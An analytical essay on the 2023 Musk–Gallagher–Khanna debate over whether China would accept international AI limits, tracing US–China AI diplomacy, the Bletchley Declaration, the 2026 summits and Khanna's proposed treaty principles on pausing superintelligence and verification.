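American rules on AI would not bind Chinese laboratories, and Khanna pressed Musk on whether China would join in regulating AI. Musk thought it would. Butts reported that Musk told the congressmen the biggest obstacle to regulation outside China was the fear that China would stay out and gain an advantage. Gallagher thought that fear was justified, and this was the sharpest disagreement of the evening.

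### Musk: the CCP has its own reason to accept limits

Musk argued that the CCP has a selfish reason to accept limits on AI, because a digital superintelligence could take power from any government, including the one whose country built it. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said. His argument does not depend on trusting the CCP or on whether it cares about the rest of humanity.

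Musk's evidence was what Chinese leaders had told him. He had spent three days in China at the end of May 2023, visiting Tesla's Shanghai factory and meeting senior officials, including the foreign minister. According to NBC San Diego, he said he had talked to them at length about AI safety, and that the idea of a superintelligence supplanting the CCP seemed to resonate. He had first described these talks on 5 June, in a Twitter Space with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. He told Kennedy he had warned the officials that an overwhelmingly powerful AI developed in China would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government", and he thought they "took that concern to heart".

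Musk told Kennedy in June that he understood China would begin regulating AI within China. In July he went further, telling the congressmen that Beijing was interested in a "cooperative international framework". Both statements may be accurate, but officials hosting a major foreign investor have good reason to sound agreeable, and expressing interest does not commit them to anything.

Musk also depended on those officials' goodwill. Tesla's Shanghai plant was the first wholly foreign-owned car factory in China, and the company could open it only after the government relaxed its rules on foreign businesses, as The Washington Times noted. His business interests are a good reason to discount his account of private meetings. They matter less to the argument itself, because whether a superintelligence would threaten the CCP does not depend on them.

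### Gallagher's reply

Gallagher asked of China, "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more dangerous to study it. He said that American experts had spent a decade arguing for sharing this work with China, and that the result was "a total, pandemic-level disaster".

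This was a poor example. It assumes that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which American intelligence agencies disagreed about in 2023. It is also about sharing a dangerous technology, whereas an AI agreement could restrict one without sharing it. Gallagher could have made the point better with the South China Sea. China had joined the United Nations convention on the law of the sea, but when a tribunal set up under the convention ruled against China's claims in 2016, China rejected the ruling.

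The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a partial answer to his question. From about 2013, factories in eastern China released large amounts of CFC-11, a gas the treaty bans. Scientists noticed the rise, traced much of it with air samples from South Korea and Japan, and published their findings. Beijing cracked down, and emissions fell. China's record here is a reason to insist on monitoring rather than to avoid an agreement. Monitoring AI would be harder because air samples can't reveal a training run, although the largest data centres are difficult to hide.

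Gallagher also doubted that fear would slow China down, even if its leaders took Musk's warning seriously. This is his best objection. A government afraid of losing control of AI may control its laboratories more tightly instead of slowing down. If it also fears that the Americans will reach superintelligence first, it has a reason to speed up.

Gallagher's remaining worry was about the near term. He expected Xi Jinping, China's leader, to use AI for "total techno totalitarian control", and he cited the technology China already used to control the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. On this view, the CCP will want more AI because it helps the party stay in power. But surveillance does not require a superintelligence. Xi could sign a ban on superintelligence and keep his surveillance system, so his desire for control gives him little reason to refuse the framework Musk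 had in mind. The framework could therefore succeed completely without addressing Gallagher's main concern.

### "Team humanity" and Taiwan

Gallagher answered Musk's "Team Humanity" with "Team Genocidal Communism", citing the CCP's threat to Taiwan and its treatment of the Uighurs. The US government has called that treatment genocide since 2021, a charge Beijing denies. After a brief change of subject, Musk called himself "kind of pro-China" and said that the country was underrated and its people "really awesome". Gallagher replied that he "fully supports the Chinese people" and that his quarrel was with the ruling party.

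Gallagher was right to distinguish the Chinese people from the CCP, because the CCP would negotiate any agreement and its officials would decide whether to let inspectors in. Even if Musk is correct about the Chinese people, that doesn't make those officials more likely to let them in.

Musk was less cheerful about Taiwan, which governs itself but which Beijing claims. He acknowledged "very significant disagreements" and hoped for good relations once the question was "resolved", but, as Edgerton pointed out, he did not say how. The omission matters because Beijing would consider the question resolved if it took over the island, which Gallagher wanted to prevent.

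Musk expected the Pacific to "get hot", based on his theory that the most likely outcome is the one an outside observer would find most entertaining. If history were a Netflix series, he said, the season finale would be a showdown between China and the West, and the series finale would be AGI. He wasn't being entirely serious, but that order of events would hurt his proposal, because the two governments would have to agree on limits to AI during a confrontation or soon after one.

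The main source for Khanna's views on China is his April 2023 interview with Albergotti. He denied that the United States and China were in a cold war and said that political leaders had to prevent one. He wanted "significant deterrence" to stop an invasion of Taiwan, continued engagement with Beijing, and a "rebalance" of trade rather than "a complete decoupling". He also wanted to keep the most sensitive chips from the CCP without ending all chip sales.

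This put Khanna between Musk and Gallagher, though on defence he was closer to Gallagher than his willingness to talk might suggest. He said that Taiwan could not win a conventional war and would need small drones, missile defence, cyber weapons and AI. A country can arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But a politician who wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster will find it harder to persuade Beijing that he wants to limit it.

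### Control at home and limits abroad

The day after the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China published the country's first regulations on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They required services open to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Developers had to obtain their training data lawfully. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government.

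The rules applied only to systems offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model of any power without breaking them, as long as it kept the model to itself. They dealt with chatbots that might embarrass or undermine the CCP and hardly addressed the risk of an AI escaping human control. Musk was right that China was "taking action" on regulation, but the regulator had published a draft in April, before his trip, so his warning cannot have been the reason.

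Beijing also judges its own compliance with domestic rules. An international limit worth having would let foreigners check compliance, which a government that keeps its companies under close control may find especially hard to accept. The July rules are therefore good evidence that the CCP wants to control AI, but very weak evidence that it would accept limits that foreigners can verify.

Whether China would accept international AI rules depends largely on whether its leaders think they could control a superintelligence. Suppose the United States and China can each either build one or hold back. If China's leaders think nobody could control it, they would expect a disaster even if China alone built one. Their best outcome is that both countries hold back, and they mainly need assurance that the Americans are doing so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If China's leaders think they could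 control a superintelligence, their best outcome is to build one while the Americans hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would be tempted to sign an agreement and cheat, and inspectors would have to catch the cheating early enough to matter.

Musk's argument holds only if the United States and China are in a stag hunt, while Gallagher's suspicion fits a prisoner's dilemma. The CCP's poor record affects how much checking the United States should demand, but it does not settle which man is right, because states with poor records still keep agreements that serve them.

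### What the two governments have agreed since

China has been willing to sign general statements. In November 2023 it joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm but set no limits. A year later, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could accept this easily because neither wanted to let a machine decide.

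Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two more practical steps. The governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. They named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Musk's "digital superintelligence" means something much narrower. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought "no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel...* (2026).

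At that summit Xi did more than Trump to promote safeguards. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This counts against Gallagher's expectation that Beijing would be the obstacle. But Xi had little to lose by asking for restraint, and a slowdown by American companies would give China time to catch up.

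The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is not in the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, which Yang and Wang (2026) wrote for the state news agency Xinhua. There, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Neither side has explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

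Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account describes those rules. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

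It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of the summit mentions no session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

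Abiri welcomed the incident channel but said it would help only after something had gone wrong. He wanted the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

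So far, none of the agreements China has joined has required either country to give up anything it wanted to build or to admit an inspector. China's participation is therefore consistent with both Musk's optimism and Gallagher's suspicion.

### Where the three men stand now

Gallagher's general view of China did not soften. In 2024 he and Raja Krishnamoorthi led the TikTok bill that Khanna voted against. That April, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *No Substitute for Victory* that the United States should try to win its competition with China rather than manage it. An incident channel is a way of managing competition, so his position offers little support for relying on one. His employer, Palantir, sells AI software to the American military, so he has a business interest he did not have when he argued with Musk.

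Musk was among the executives at the White House state dinner for Xi in September 2026. His attendance shows that he is still on good terms with both governments, but it doesn't show whether he still thinks Beijing would accept binding AI rules.

Khanna has changed the most, from asking in 2023 whether China would cooperate to trying to find out himself. As the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, he asked the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards caught up. They did not reply by his deadline of 22 September, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

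He wrote again later that month, telling the companies, "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology." Musk had told him something similar three years earlier. He asked whether they were developing self-improving AI or superintelligence, how they tested their models, whether they could shut down a system that escaped control, and whether they would allow independent inspections. He also accused them of involvement in censorship, human rights abuses and support for China's military.

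The missed deadline is little evidence of Beijing's intentions, because a Chinese company would take a considerable political risk by promising a member of that committee anything without its government's approval. Khanna concluded that each refusal strengthened the case for a treaty between the two governments.

He also asked the US intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi and the CCP understand catastrophic AI risks, including AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. This may be his most useful request, because Musk and Gallagher had disagreed about how China's leaders would act on such fears, and their only evidence from inside the Chinese government was Musk's account of his meetings.

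Khanna's five principles for a treaty are a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on AGI, mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing, and verification that China is complying. He defines AGI as AI that "exceeds human capabilities", so his use of the term is closer to Musk's digital superintelligence than to its usual meaning. The list reflects both Musk's hope for a shared framework and Gallagher's distrust of China.

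Verification is the difficult part. China would be unlikely to admit inspectors unless American laboratories did too, and both countries would worry about losing commercial and military secrets. Khanna has proposed joint working groups of scientists to develop ways of checking compliance. Reliable checks could make an agreement possible even with little trust between the two countries. Without them, the pause might bind only the more honest side.

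In early December Khanna conceded that "a comprehensive treaty will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, according to Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*. He suggested faster action in three areas. He wanted Beijing to stop Chinese companies' models from automating cyberattacks, and both governments to restrict access to advanced AI models for biology. Each country could start on these two by itself, because safeguards against hackers and terrorists protect it even if the other does nothing. His third proposal, to "stop AGI while we can", would still require the treaty.
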